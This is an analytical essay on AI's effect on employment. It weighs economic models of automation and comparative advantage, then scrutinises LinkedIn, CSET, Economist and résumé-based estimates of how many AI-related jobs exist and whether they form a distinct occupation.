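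Cheaper computing would increase total labour. If computing cost 0.01 per unit instead of 0.1, and each unit took 0.01 hours of labour, the price would be 0.02 and total labour would be 3.5 times its starting level. But if AI needed no human time, total labour would be zero at any price and elasticity.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* assumes that checking each automated task takes a fifth of the time a human used to spend doing it. That assumption happens to put hours in this example at their peak, 22 percent above the start. So a forecast of job growth can depend almost entirely on how much checking AI needs. The example also treats all hours as alike, so it doesn't show whether the extra hours would go to programmers, or to forward-deployed engineers while the number of programmers falls.

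### The horse comparison

Wassily Leontief was one of the forecasters whose gloomy projections for clerical work Hunt and Hunt rejected. In the early 1980s, he expected people's role in production to shrink, as the role of horses in farming had when tractors arrived.

Horses had also benefited from earlier machines. Railways replaced them on long journeys but brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses pulled the carts and cabs for the rest of the trip. The United States had over 20 million horses and mules in 1900, several times as many as in 1840. In the task model, the railway displaced horses from some tasks and created new ones in which they were still better than machines. Then petrol engines took over the short trips and the ploughing too, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

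The growth of programming since the 1950s may not show that AI will create jobs for people. People still had to decide what a payroll program should do, so better compilers left more of that work to them. They also had to choose the assumptions in a spreadsheet. If an AI system can write the program, choose the assumptions and check the result, it may also do the new tasks it gives rise to. Something similar happened to horses, whose work had grown for sixty years by 1900, partly because railways created trips to and from stations. Petrol engines later took over those trips.

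The comparison with horses is limited because horses could only pull and carry, whereas people can learn many kinds of work. People also own the businesses, buy the products and vote, and can decide to keep certain jobs for themselves. These differences make people less likely to be replaced as horses were, but learning new work helps only if some tasks remain that machines can't do more cheaply.

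### Models of full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small pieces that never change, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. Each piece requires a certain amount of computing, and available computing grows exponentially, so machines can do harder and harder pieces.

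Korinek and Suh therefore see a new job as a new combination of old activities. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output you want, writing a request, reading the answer, judging it and trying again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If machines can do each of these activities, the job's newness doesn't protect it from automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people do new tasks at first, whereas in Korinek and Suh's, machines may be able to do them from the start.

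They simulated four scenarios. In the first, machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages rise by roughly 2 percent a year indefinitely. In the second, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In the third, this takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first but start growing around the ninth year, when businesses have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

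Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines start out able to do about 61 percent of tasks. If the number of machines stayed the same, workers would no longer be scarce once machines could do more than about 82 percent. There would be too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so people would have to do some of those tasks for what a machine would earn. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, that is a little over a third of the starting wage. Building more machines raises the threshold, so they describe the outcome as a race between automation and investment.

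Looking further ahead, Restrepo (2025) assumes in *We Won't be Missed* that AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. (He co-authored the task model and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which sells AI.) He separates bottleneck work, which the economy must keep expanding to grow, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and court judgments may be supplementary.

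In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would hold back an economy whose computing power keeps growing. People may still do some of it, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to them, but nobody can earn more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. Output keeps growing while wages level off, so labour's share of income, now roughly 60 percent in rich countries, falls towards zero. In that long run, half of all people could stop working with almost no effect on output, whereas today the economy would collapse.

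His model also gives a reason not to assume that high salaries in new AI jobs will last. If a lack of better algorithms is what limits automation, workers who do the last task that machines can't yet do may earn a large premium, because everyone needs that task and few people can do it. The premium disappears abruptly when AI learns the task. Forward-deployed engineers could therefore be very well paid in the last years before AI replaces them.

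Restrepo is in one way more optimistic than Korinek and Suh, since he shows that workers as a group earn at least as much with AGI as they did before it. The two results are compatible because his starting point is an economy with no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, the low wage that follows full automation is also exactly what workers would earn with no machines. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with machines. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, and doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

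### Why comparative advantage protects work but not wages

The most common reply to these models is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why two countries gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the AI version in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper. Even if AGI surpassed people as far as people surpass ants, it could still gain from trading with us, because doing one task takes time it could spend on another.

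Suppose a computer running AI can do $100 worth of drug research or answer 20 customer calls in an hour. Each call it answers costs $5 in lost research. A person can answer only five calls an hour, but that frees the computer to do $25 more research. An employer will therefore pay up to $25 an hour for the person and use the computer for research.

If the AI improves and can answer 200 calls an hour, each call costs 50 cents in lost research, and the person's hour is worth $2.50. The same happens if the AI stays as it is but computers become so plentiful that the next one would add only $10 an hour in research. In both cases the person still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, and an employer would still gain by hiring her at $2.50. But that is below the US minimum wage and too little to live on. Horses were in this position by 1960, when most could still pull a cart but their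 work was worth less than the hay they ate.

Comparative advantage means that people will have something useful to do, but their wage depends on how much computing their work saves and what that computing is worth. Restrepo thinks the wage would settle above zero, because additional computing always increases output and so keeps some value. He also argues that people and AI would not each keep to their own specialities, because a large enough AI sector would do both kinds of work and set the price for both.

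Computing is scarce for now, but it is hard to say how scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second, and Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. If AI needed as much computing as a brain, all those chips could replace between ten thousand and a million people, and using them for customer calls would be wasteful. But many tasks need far less. Korinek and Suh point out that a sum takes a computer one operation, while a brain uses the equivalent of billions. Office work, including programming, may be much closer to arithmetic than to walking over rough ground in how much computing it needs.

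Cheap computing helps workers when the work still needs their contribution, and hurts them when AI can replace their remaining hours. This is why it added jobs in the software example but lowers wages in the argument from scarcity.

### Work that people might keep

Some work may stay with people because buyers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle. They add that people spend more on things like healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, which could raise demand for such work. Korinek and Suh describe "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, that a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep rising even when full automation is possible.

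Restrepo doubts that the preference for human workers would survive a much better alternative. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from superior AI care because it lacked the human touch. He is probably right about medical diagnosis and wrong about football. But athletes, priests and judges are old occupations, so the preference for humans supports the view that people will have work, but is not evidence of a new class of AI jobs.

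Legal responsibility is more relevant to AI jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) responds directly to Restrepo, arguing that the economy would be worse off without people's work. If AI agents produce work faster than anyone can check it, the economy fills up with output that looks valuable but isn't. People therefore have to decide what the systems should aim for, check what they produce and take on liability, so that there is someone to sue when something goes wrong. All of this would be AI-related work.

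But responsibility need not take many hours. One engineer could sign off a thousand programs a year if AI did most of the checking and her signature mainly established who was legally liable. That would put software near the bottom row of the table, with 0.01 hours of human work per unit. Responsibility would create many jobs only if the law or customers required a person to examine the work.

Physical work may be the most lasting bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, so that physical tasks need much more computing than mental ones. (The paradox is that things people find easy, like seeing and moving, are often harder for computers than mathematics.) If physical tasks need enough computing, people keep doing the bottleneck physical work for a long time. If the computing needed is infinite, or if computing stops growing, people keep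 that work permanently and labour's share of income stays above zero. This would favour electricians and builders, including those who work on data centres, but would do little for people who program or adapt AI on a screen.

Automation may also be slow because the price of computing is falling more slowly than it used to. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of computer vision which found that employing people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. But they also note that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. So a slowdown in chips alone would not stop AI from getting cheaper.

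### The expert and the routine parts of a job

When people keep only part of a job, its pay depends on which part they keep. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two office jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks lost mostly routine tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the ones that need training, such as working out why two sets of figures don't match. Inventory clerks lost their most skilled tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking shelves.

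| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson argue that when automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people can do the job, so employment falls and inflation-adjusted pay rises. When it removes the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. Thompson told MIT Sloan that taxi driving is an example of the second case. Drivers once had to know the streets, but satellite navigation replaced that knowledge, which led to lower pay and many more drivers.

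One study of 303 occupations measured expertise without relying on anyone's opinion of a job. It counted a task as expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing. It then compared official descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Occupations whose remaining tasks became more expert generally saw higher pay and lower employment, and those whose tasks became less expert saw the opposite. Separately, occupations that gained tasks also gained workers.

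The theory assumes that whoever does the expert part of a job must also do the rest, so an employer can't hand the easy tasks to a lower-paid worker. It also assumes that the elasticity of demand is above one. If it is below one, the number of accounting clerks could have fallen even without a shortage of qualified people, because companies needed less of their work. Autor and Thompson accept that this alternative explanation is plausible. It is a strong one for these clerks because accounting packages took over posting, their largest task.

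*Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson (2026), applies the idea to software engineers. Writing standard code is a routine chore for a senior engineer, so AI leaves her more time for design, but writing working code is the expert part of a junior engineer's job. Their theory predicts that junior pay will fall, and that employment may rise as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but can't program well. They also see a problem with training, because firms can't all hire engineers who got their experience elsewhere. They expect apprenticeships or something like medical residencies to provide the training, although nobody has shown that this will happen.

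By the same reasoning, AI could more easily produce a large class of AI jobs or a well-paid one than a class that is both. If it removes the hard parts of building and adapting AI systems, many people could do the work, but pay would be low, as in stock-keeping. A small group of experts would be well paid if it removes only the easy parts. Programming in its growth years was both large and well paid because demand for software rose faster than the supply of people who could write it.

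Autor and Thompson list forward-deployed engineers among jobs that American statistical agencies didn't recognise before 2025. But they are unsure whether working alongside AI will last. In chess, teams of a person and a computer could briefly beat any computer alone, until computers improved and the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, but less sure about 2040 and 2050.

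### What would count as evidence

For AI to create a large class of jobs, demand for software and AI services must be elastic, and people must remain a large part of the cost. Rising sales would be evidence of elastic demand, because total spending rises when the price falls only if the elasticity is above one, but they would be little evidence about jobs. In the worked example, at 0.01 hours per unit, customers spend three times as much on software as they did before AI, while employment falls by 73 percent. A better measure is the share of costs that companies selling AI systems spend on staff rather than computing, and whether that share falls as their products mature.

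The prediction that the precedent will fail depends on AI taking over new tasks soon after they appear. The best evidence would be how much time people spend per client on particular tasks, such as writing prompts, checking an agent's code or fitting a system to a client's records. If that time keeps falling while the results stay as good, reinstatement is failing in the way that Korinek and Suh describe. Steady times from one generation of models to the next would count against the prediction. Tests of AI on AI-related work can show which of these tasks it can do, but a firm will switch only when the whole cost, including the checking, is lower than the wage.

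The argument from comparative advantage holds only if computing stays expensive compared with what people can do. To check this, one can track the cost of having AI complete an hour of human work. A job is safe for now if that cost is well above the wage, and at risk if it is below the wage and falling. The argument that buyers want some work done by a person is supported if they keep paying more for it after trying an AI service of the same quality. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay and employment move in opposite directions when the expertise a job needs changes. If junior engineers lose both pay and jobs, weak demand for their work is a better explanation.

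## Counts of AI-related jobs so far

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States build AI systems for a living. CSET's previous method gives nearly 28 million because it counted whole occupations, mixing people who build AI with people who use it and people whose work it might change. Other organisations define AI jobs differently and base their counts on job adverts, professional profiles or official employment figures, each of which misses some jobs and overcounts others.

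### Adverts, profiles and trends

Job adverts are public, dated and plentiful, and many state the pay. But employers also advertise to replace people who leave, post one vacancy on several sites, and abandon vacancies they can't fill. CSET's figures suggest how much the number of adverts can differ from the number of new jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita found 331,445 American adverts for AI development in 2025. If each one had added a job, the workforce, now 519,000, would have been under 190,000 little more than a year earlier. They found 1.6 million such adverts since 2010, about three for every person who now does the work. Counting adverts also leaves out people who move into AI work inside their own company, and one advert can lead to ten hires.

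Someone must also decide which adverts are for AI jobs. At CSET, experts labelled 1,023 adverts by hand, mainly from the duties described. Software extended their judgements to 50,000 adverts, which were used to train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). In a test on 108 other adverts, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI jobs and wrongly added seven. That is a good result, but AI jobs are so rare that even a small error rate can distort the count. The classifier marked 0.8 percent of all 2025 adverts as AI development. If it wrongly marked one ordinary advert in 250, about half of that total would be false. The test included only 63 ordinary adverts, too few to rule out such an error rate.

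Profiles on LinkedIn, the professional networking site, can be used to count people instead of vacancies, because they show what job each member claims to hold and when it changed. But members choose their own titles, and Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn's list of fast-growing jobs includes updated information as well as new appointments. *LinkedIn data*, a guide on the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains how the company defines an AI job. LinkedIn sorts titles into about 15,000 occupations and merges these into about 3,600 jobs. It counts a job as an AI job if people need AI skills to do it, which it judges by how common those skills are among the people who hold it. As members add AI skills to their profiles, more jobs could therefore be counted as AI jobs even if nobody is hired. The counts also leave out workers without profiles, probably including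 many electricians and data annotators.

Rathinam and Kinoshita combine the two sources to estimate the number of workers from the adverts. They assume that if half of the adverts for data scientists are for AI development, half of all data scientists do that work. Nobody has tested this assumption for AI. A fast-growing speciality may have a larger share of adverts than of workers, in which case their estimate of 519,000 is too high.

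Official statistics avoid the problem of job titles. An analyst picks occupations close to AI and measures how much faster they have grown than a benchmark. This method counts filled jobs, but it attributes the whole difference to AI. Employment of programmers and software developers rose by 36 percent between 2010 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it, so these occupations might have outgrown the benchmark even without AI. The method also misses AI jobs in slow-growing occupations and any jobs that AI eliminated in fast-growing ones.

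### Where the main figures come from

The most quoted number is 1.3 million new AI jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. It comes from one chart in LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (January 2026). The chart has five groups: data annotators, AI engineers, heads of AI, AI forensic analysts, and a combined group for forward-deployed engineers and the managers who work with them. Annotators account for 774,000 of the total, or 59 percent, and no other group exceeds 298,000. LinkedIn gives no method for this chart, though it does for many others in the report. On another page it calls the 1.3 million "job opportunities", which could mean adverts.

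LinkedIn separately counts more than 600,000 net new data-centre jobs worldwide "over the past year", a different period from the one for its 1.3 million figure. These hires include software engineers and people who work off site. Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, gives both figures in one sentence in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, so readers may add them together. But LinkedIn's press release, *A New World of Work* (2026), includes data-centre technicians in the 1.3 million, so the sum may count some people twice.

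In October 2026 LinkedIn raised its estimate to "roughly 2 million new jobs". LinkedIn gave no period, place or method for this figure, as Rijo (2026) points out in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*. The figure is close to the sum of the two January figures, and it is impossible to tell whether LinkedIn did a new count or added those two together.

The usual figure for the United States is 640,000 AI-related jobs between 2023 and 2025. The Wall Street Journal credits it to LinkedIn's analysis of job adverts and notes that it leaves out temporary construction work on data centres. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* gives 639,000 job postings, but Digital Today, a Korean technology site, attributes the figure to hiring data. The 640,000 are probably adverts, so the number of people who started work could be considerably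 lower.

LinkedIn has a commercial interest in all these numbers. It sells job adverts, recruitment software and courses, and its January report promotes its hiring products as a way to fill jobs 30 percent faster. Its owner, Microsoft, sells AI and runs data centres.

In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* put the number of AI-related jobs in the United States at about one million. Two groups account for nearly all of them. Since 2022, employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists has grown by roughly 730,000 more than it would have at the growth rate of professional employment overall. Since 2023, five industries involved in building data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, have added about 320,000 more jobs than construction and manufacturing trends would suggest. The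 Economist accepts that AI did not create all of these jobs, since grid upgrades and other factory building also raised demand for electricians.

The Economist also cites preliminary research by Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. He used career histories, mostly from LinkedIn, to identify jobs that would not exist without AI. He estimates that they make up about 1 percent of professional jobs, or roughly one million. If both figures were exact, there would be 100 million professional jobs, well over half of all American jobs, so he must either define "professional" very broadly or have rounded generously.

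| Source | Estimate | Place and period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 1.3 million | World, 2023–25 | Five groups of AI roles, method not given |
| LinkedIn | Over 600,000 | World, the year before January 2026 | Net new data-centre jobs |
| CBS News, from LinkedIn | 639,000 | US, 2023–25 | Adverts for AI roles |
| The Economist | 730,000 | US, since 2022 | Growth above trend in nearby professions |
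| The Economist | 320,000 | US, since 2023 | Growth above trend in five industries |
| The Economist, from Levanon | About 1 million | US, 2026 | Jobs that depend on AI, from career histories |
| Rathinam and Kinoshita | 519,000 | US, March 2026 | People who build AI systems |

Most of these estimates overlap. A software engineer in Texas who answered an advert and became an AI engineer at a start-up in 2024 could be counted in the 1.3 million, the 639,000, the 730,000, Levanon's million and CSET's 519,000. If nobody replaced her at her old company, her move did not raise total employment.

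The Economist compares its count of a million jobs with the roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers have attributed to AI since mid-2023, and concludes that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. But layoff announcements don't include jobs lost when employers don't replace people who leave. According to the same article, employment has fallen since January 2023 by about 10 percent among customer-service workers and roughly 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants. AI may have caused only part of these declines, just as it caused only part of the growth among engineers.

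### In proportion to the workforce

About 170 million people work in the United States. CSET's figure of 519,000 is 0.3 percent of that total, and The Economist's figure of one million is 0.6 percent. More than six million Americans work in computer occupations, about twelve times as many as build AI.

Programming also started small. In 1970, about two decades after companies began selling computers, the United States had 176,500 programmers, about 0.2 percent of all workers. By the Census Bureau's broader count, computer workers made up 0.6 percent of the labour force. AI jobs have therefore reached about the share that computing had in 1970, and they are still growing.

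But AI already had a workforce before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) from PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, finds that adverts for AI jobs in the United States, defined by skills, peaked at 874,000 in 2022. Many of the people CSET counts are data scientists and data engineers who were doing similar work before language models became popular.

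The mix of jobs also resembles computing's in 1970, when keypunch and computer operators held 59 percent of computer jobs. Data annotators hold 59 percent of the 1.3 million AI-related jobs LinkedIn counted. The identical percentages are a coincidence, but in both cases most of the new jobs were in supporting roles, and the operators' jobs did not last.

### AI engineers

AI engineers build and maintain products that use AI models. For example, they connect a language model to a company's records, test its answers and change the system when it makes mistakes. Kory Kantenga, LinkedIn's head of economics for the Americas, told CBS News that the job "comes down to building models" and then evaluating and updating them. The technology industry hires the most AI engineers, followed by finance. Their median advertised salary is $166,000, according to The News International's *LinkedIn data reveals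 who really wins in AI hiring* (2026).

AI engineers are a smaller group than one might expect from the publicity. Of the 639,000 American adverts, 75,000, or 12 percent, were for AI engineers. LinkedIn reports that the job has grown thirteenfold worldwide since 2023, so very few people have held the title for more than three years, and it is too early to tell how long such careers last.

The companies that train the underlying models employ fewer people still. They average 2,400 employees, with a median of 800, according to LinkedIn's January report. Their workforce grew by 92 percent in a year, but only 28 percent of their staff have AI expertise by LinkedIn's definition. Many of the specialists are titled "member of technical staff", which covers research and software engineering. The median advertised pay for that role is $223,000, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI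 jobs boom* (2026).

### Forward-deployed engineers

The title "forward-deployed engineer" comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that used it long before the AI boom. At an insurer or a hospital, the engineer must first learn how the staff process a claim or a referral. The median advertised pay in the United States was $199,000, according to LinkedIn data. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reports an average base salary of about 1.2 million rupees in India, less than a tenth as much.

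Adverts for these engineers have multiplied from a very small base. PYMNTS reports that monthly listings rose by more than 800 percent between January and September 2025. By August 2026, LinkedIn ranked the role third among AI occupations in American adverts. Such multiples are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, since a nineteenfold increase could mean a rise from 50 adverts to 950.

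Growth can also slow quickly. India had 19 times as many adverts in June 2026 as a year earlier, but only about six times as many in August. Indeed, the job site that published the figures, still sees a deeper shift in how companies use technology. A few months of data are weak evidence for that, and Indeed makes its money from job adverts.

The software company Box has 13 new job categories, with titles such as AI architect, AI solutions manager, model evaluator (who tests which model suits a task) and AI business automation engineer. Levie, its chief executive, says Box needs more people because it sells AI to customers, many of whom could not get it working on their own. He adds that AI has made some staff more productive, which created bottlenecks elsewhere that also needed people. Box's experience may not be typical, because a company that only buys AI would not need the customer-facing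 roles, so its count should not be extrapolated to all American companies. Box's forward-deployed engineers, who help customers get AI working, will have work only for as long as customers need that help.

### Data annotators

Most of the 1.3 million jobs that LinkedIn counts, and describes as "highly skilled", are in annotation. An annotator might compare two chatbot replies and choose the better one, or mark the objects in a picture so that a model can learn to recognise them. In the United States, the median advertised pay for annotation is $51,000, compared with $80,000 for the typical advert outside AI.

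The $51,000 figure may make annotation jobs look more secure than they are. The Wall Street Journal reports that the new jobs include hourly work, and annotation is easy to organise by the project. Once annotators have labelled a set of examples, their next job depends on a developer needing a new set. A count of annotation jobs created over two years therefore doesn't show how many annotators are working today. Some of the 774,000 jobs may have lasted only a few weeks.

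### Data-centre builders and technicians

Spending on AI infrastructure is about $500 billion a year higher than in 2022, according to Goldman Sachs figures in The Economist. This pays for electricians, cooling specialists, engineers who connect sites to the power grid, and factory workers who make transformers. Spending on data-centre construction in the United States is more than $75 billion a year, up nearly 60 percent from a year earlier.

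Employers are raising pay to attract these workers. Advertised wages for installation and maintenance jobs at data centres are about 40 percent higher than those for comparable jobs elsewhere, according to Indeed. In the year to June 2026, hourly earnings rose by more than 13 percent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 percent among electrical contractors.

Electricians and builders have this work only while companies keep building data centres. Technicians, who replace failed servers and monitor the power and cooling, have work for as long as the centre runs. Technicians and data-centre engineers are the most common recent hires, making up 12 and 9 percent in LinkedIn's worldwide figures. LinkedIn also estimates that the United States gained nearly half a million data-centre jobs between 2023 and 2025, compared with The Economist's estimate of 320,000. LinkedIn's estimate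 includes software engineers, while The Economist's includes factory workers and contractors. Data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites, so some of these jobs would exist without AI.

### Who gets the jobs

Women got 26 percent of American AI jobs in 2025 and 50 percent of jobs outside AI, according to LinkedIn. They made up 20 percent of new heads of AI and 18 percent of new members of technical staff. Annotation, the lowest-paid role listed here, was split about evenly between women and men. LinkedIn takes the hiring figures from members' profiles and the pay figures from job adverts, so it has not measured what the women and men it counts earn.

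Education is an even higher barrier, since 91 percent of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, and the share is above 95 percent in many of the best-paid roles. Women without degrees are therefore likely to gain little, as they did when office software spread, even though most of the secretaries now losing their jobs are women. Skilled trades are the main exception. LinkedIn classes data-centre technicians among roles that don't usually require a degree.

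The News International reports that Generation Z, the oldest of whom are in their late twenties, make up more than two-thirds of new forward-deployed and AI engineers. People aged 30 to 45 hold most head-of-AI jobs, which have a median advertised pay of $236,000.

AI workers also cluster in a few places. Kimbrough (2025), LinkedIn's chief economist, reports in *How AI is Changing the Workforce* that 1.7 percent of LinkedIn members in Washington State and Massachusetts have AI expertise, compared with 0.8 percent nationally and 0.5 percent in Florida. Specialists are eight times as likely as other members to move abroad, and India and Israel lose more of them than they gain. According to Digital Today, a few firms do most of the hiring.

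### New work and new titles

Employers can also create an "AI job" by renaming an old one. Indeed found 264 frequently advertised titles that mentioned AI in 2022 and 822 in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title*. Nearly two-thirds were outside technology, such as "AI marketing manager" and "responsible AI counsel". An AI marketing manager probably still runs marketing campaigns, and a responsible AI counsel is a lawyer working on a new subject.

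LinkedIn writes that AI engineers, annotators and forward-deployed engineers "didn't exist five years ago". But Palantir was using the title "forward-deployed engineer" more than five years ago, and people were labelling images for AI systems well before 2021. "AI engineer" has overtaken "machine learning engineer" as the most common AI role in LinkedIn's job adverts, though some of that change is probably a new name for the same work.

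Job duties are a better guide than job titles to what counts as new AI work. When Rathinam and Kinoshita sorted adverts by duties, 94 percent of those for machine learning engineers were for AI development, but only 66 percent of those for AI engineers were. The other AI engineer adverts mostly described ordinary software work, and one generative AI engineer's main duty was to teach clients about AI. Judged by duties, the work is more clearly new for people who design tests for models, look for ways to make them misbehave before customers do, or study why they behave as they do, because these tasks make little sense without AI.

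Estimates of the size of the AI job market differ by a factor of five depending on whether they count titles, keywords or duties. In December 2025, 4.2 percent of adverts on Indeed mentioned AI. Digital Today puts AI-related jobs at 3.4 percent of American adverts for 2025, while CSET finds that 0.8 percent were for building AI. Most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures probably comes from jobs in marketing, personnel and data analysis, which are existing occupations whose workers will use AI.

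## Whether AI work is becoming a distinct occupation

Employers can easily invent job titles, so a count of titles can't show that an occupation exists. For example, "data engineer" is a common title, but O\*NET splits the people who hold it among database architects, statisticians and data scientists. Accounting is an occupation because accountants at different companies share skills, training and a career path, and employers recognise them as a group.

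Whether AI work is a distinct occupation matters most to someone who loses her job. A prompt engineer can take her skills to another employer if prompt engineering is an occupation, but if it was only one company's name for a marketing job that involved a chatbot, she has to look for marketing work again. AI engineers have held their title too briefly for anyone to trace their careers, so researchers have mostly studied the skills and the people who use them.

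### A test on résumés

In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) used natural language processing, the analysis of text by computer, to look for an AI occupation in a pool of 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. The résumés came from his employer, BOLD, which runs résumé-building websites. He kept those containing at least one of 34 AI or computing keywords and drew 15,000 at random for each half-year, which gave him 105,000 résumés for his main results. He recorded how often each of 364 terms, most of them technical, appeared in each résumé.

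Nordfors thinks an occupation has two parts, a shared vocabulary and a group of people who resemble each other, and he tested them separately. To test for a shared vocabulary, he looked for terms that appear together on résumés more often than they would by chance. Suppose 300 of the 15,000 résumés mention LangChain, a toolkit for building software on language models, and 500 mention RAG, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. By chance, about ten résumés would mention both. If 150 do, people who use one tend to use the other. To estimate what chance would produce, he had a computer redistribute each term among the résumés at random 200 times. He counted two terms as linked if they appeared together more often in the real résumés than in the shuffled ones.

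Technical terms often appear together anyway, and 41 percent of all pairs were linked in late 2025. He therefore divided the share of linked pairs within a group of terms by the share among all terms. A ratio of 1 means the group is no more closely connected than the terms in general.

He compared people in the same way, linking two résumés if they shared more of the 364 terms than chance would produce. Then he removed the AI terms and repeated the comparison. Two accountants' résumés would still look alike without the word "accountant", because both would mention audits, tax returns and ledgers. If AI workers' résumés stop looking alike once the AI terms are removed, the workers probably have little else in common.

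Nordfors first tried the method on two kinds of work he thought he understood. Web developers passed both parts. Among their 69 typical terms, 91 percent of pairs were linked, a ratio of 2.2, and the developers themselves resembled each other slightly more than chance would explain (ratio 1.12, range 1.03 to 1.21). Data engineering failed the first part because its typical terms never formed their own group and always clustered with those of business analysts. This fits how O\*NET splits the title.

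### A vocabulary without a group

The AI vocabulary appeared suddenly. Of the 231 possible pairs among 22 AI terms, 39 were linked in December 2023 and 89 in January 2024. A general lull in December does not explain the jump, because only 45 pairs were linked in October, when links among technical terms in general were about as common as in January. By late 2025, 199 pairs were linked.

No group of people formed around the AI vocabulary. The table gives the ratio for the AI terms, then the ratios for two sets of people after Nordfors deleted those terms. The specialists are people whose résumés name particular AI tools or techniques, not just "AI" or "ChatGPT".

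| Half-year | AI terms | Everyone who mentions AI | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.76 |
| 2023, first | 1.05 | 1.04 | 2.31 |
| 2023, second | 1.36 | 0.89 | 1.74 |
| 2024, first | 2.07 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| 2024, second | 2.08 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 2025, first | 2.14 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 2025, second | 2.08 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Before ChatGPT, the people who mentioned AI were mainly machine-learning and data-science practitioners, and they had a lot in common besides AI. Then business analysts, project managers and marketers began to mention it too, and by mid-2023 the people mentioning AI no longer resembled one another. The specialists stayed similar to one another for longer, but their number in the sample grew from 229 to 1,686, and the newcomers had less and less in common with the original members. Nordfors describes these newcomers as data engineers, analysts and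 DevOps specialists (who automate the release and running of software) adding AI tools to their existing work.

People who mentioned AI in late 2025 looked very similar to one another, with a similarity ratio of 3.12 when the AI terms were included. Deleting seven general terms, such as "AI", "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", reduced the ratio to 0.92. When 15 technical terms, such as "LangChain" and "RAG", were deleted instead, the ratio was 3.24. So these people looked alike because they used the same general buzzwords. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations and is not forming a new one.

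### How far to trust the résumés

The result is good evidence that AI skills spread faster than any profession could form around them, but weaker evidence that no profession is forming among the specialists. When Nordfors sorted all the résumés into seven groups, only the web developers clearly resembled each other. The AI group had a ratio of 0.94, just below the level of chance, and the results for the other five, including DevOps and business analysis, were inconclusive. Since the test couldn't confirm that DevOps specialists are a group, it might also miss a small group of AI engineers.

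He also interprets the deletion test in two ways. Early in the paper, he treats a resemblance that disappears with the vocabulary as a sign of a real occupation, because the words hold the group together. Later he treats the same result as a sign that the AI group is not a real occupation. The second interpretation is reasonable here, since the buzzwords accounted for all the resemblance and the technical terms for none. But he reports no deletion test for web developers, so we have no benchmark for how alike members of an established occupation would look without their shared vocabulary.

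Résumés also list past jobs, so if a web developer and a statistician both become AI engineers, their résumés will differ for years, even if they now do identical work. Many programmers of the 1950s and 1960s came from mathematics, while others came from business or a private computer school, so a test based on similar résumés might also have failed to identify programming as a distinct occupation.

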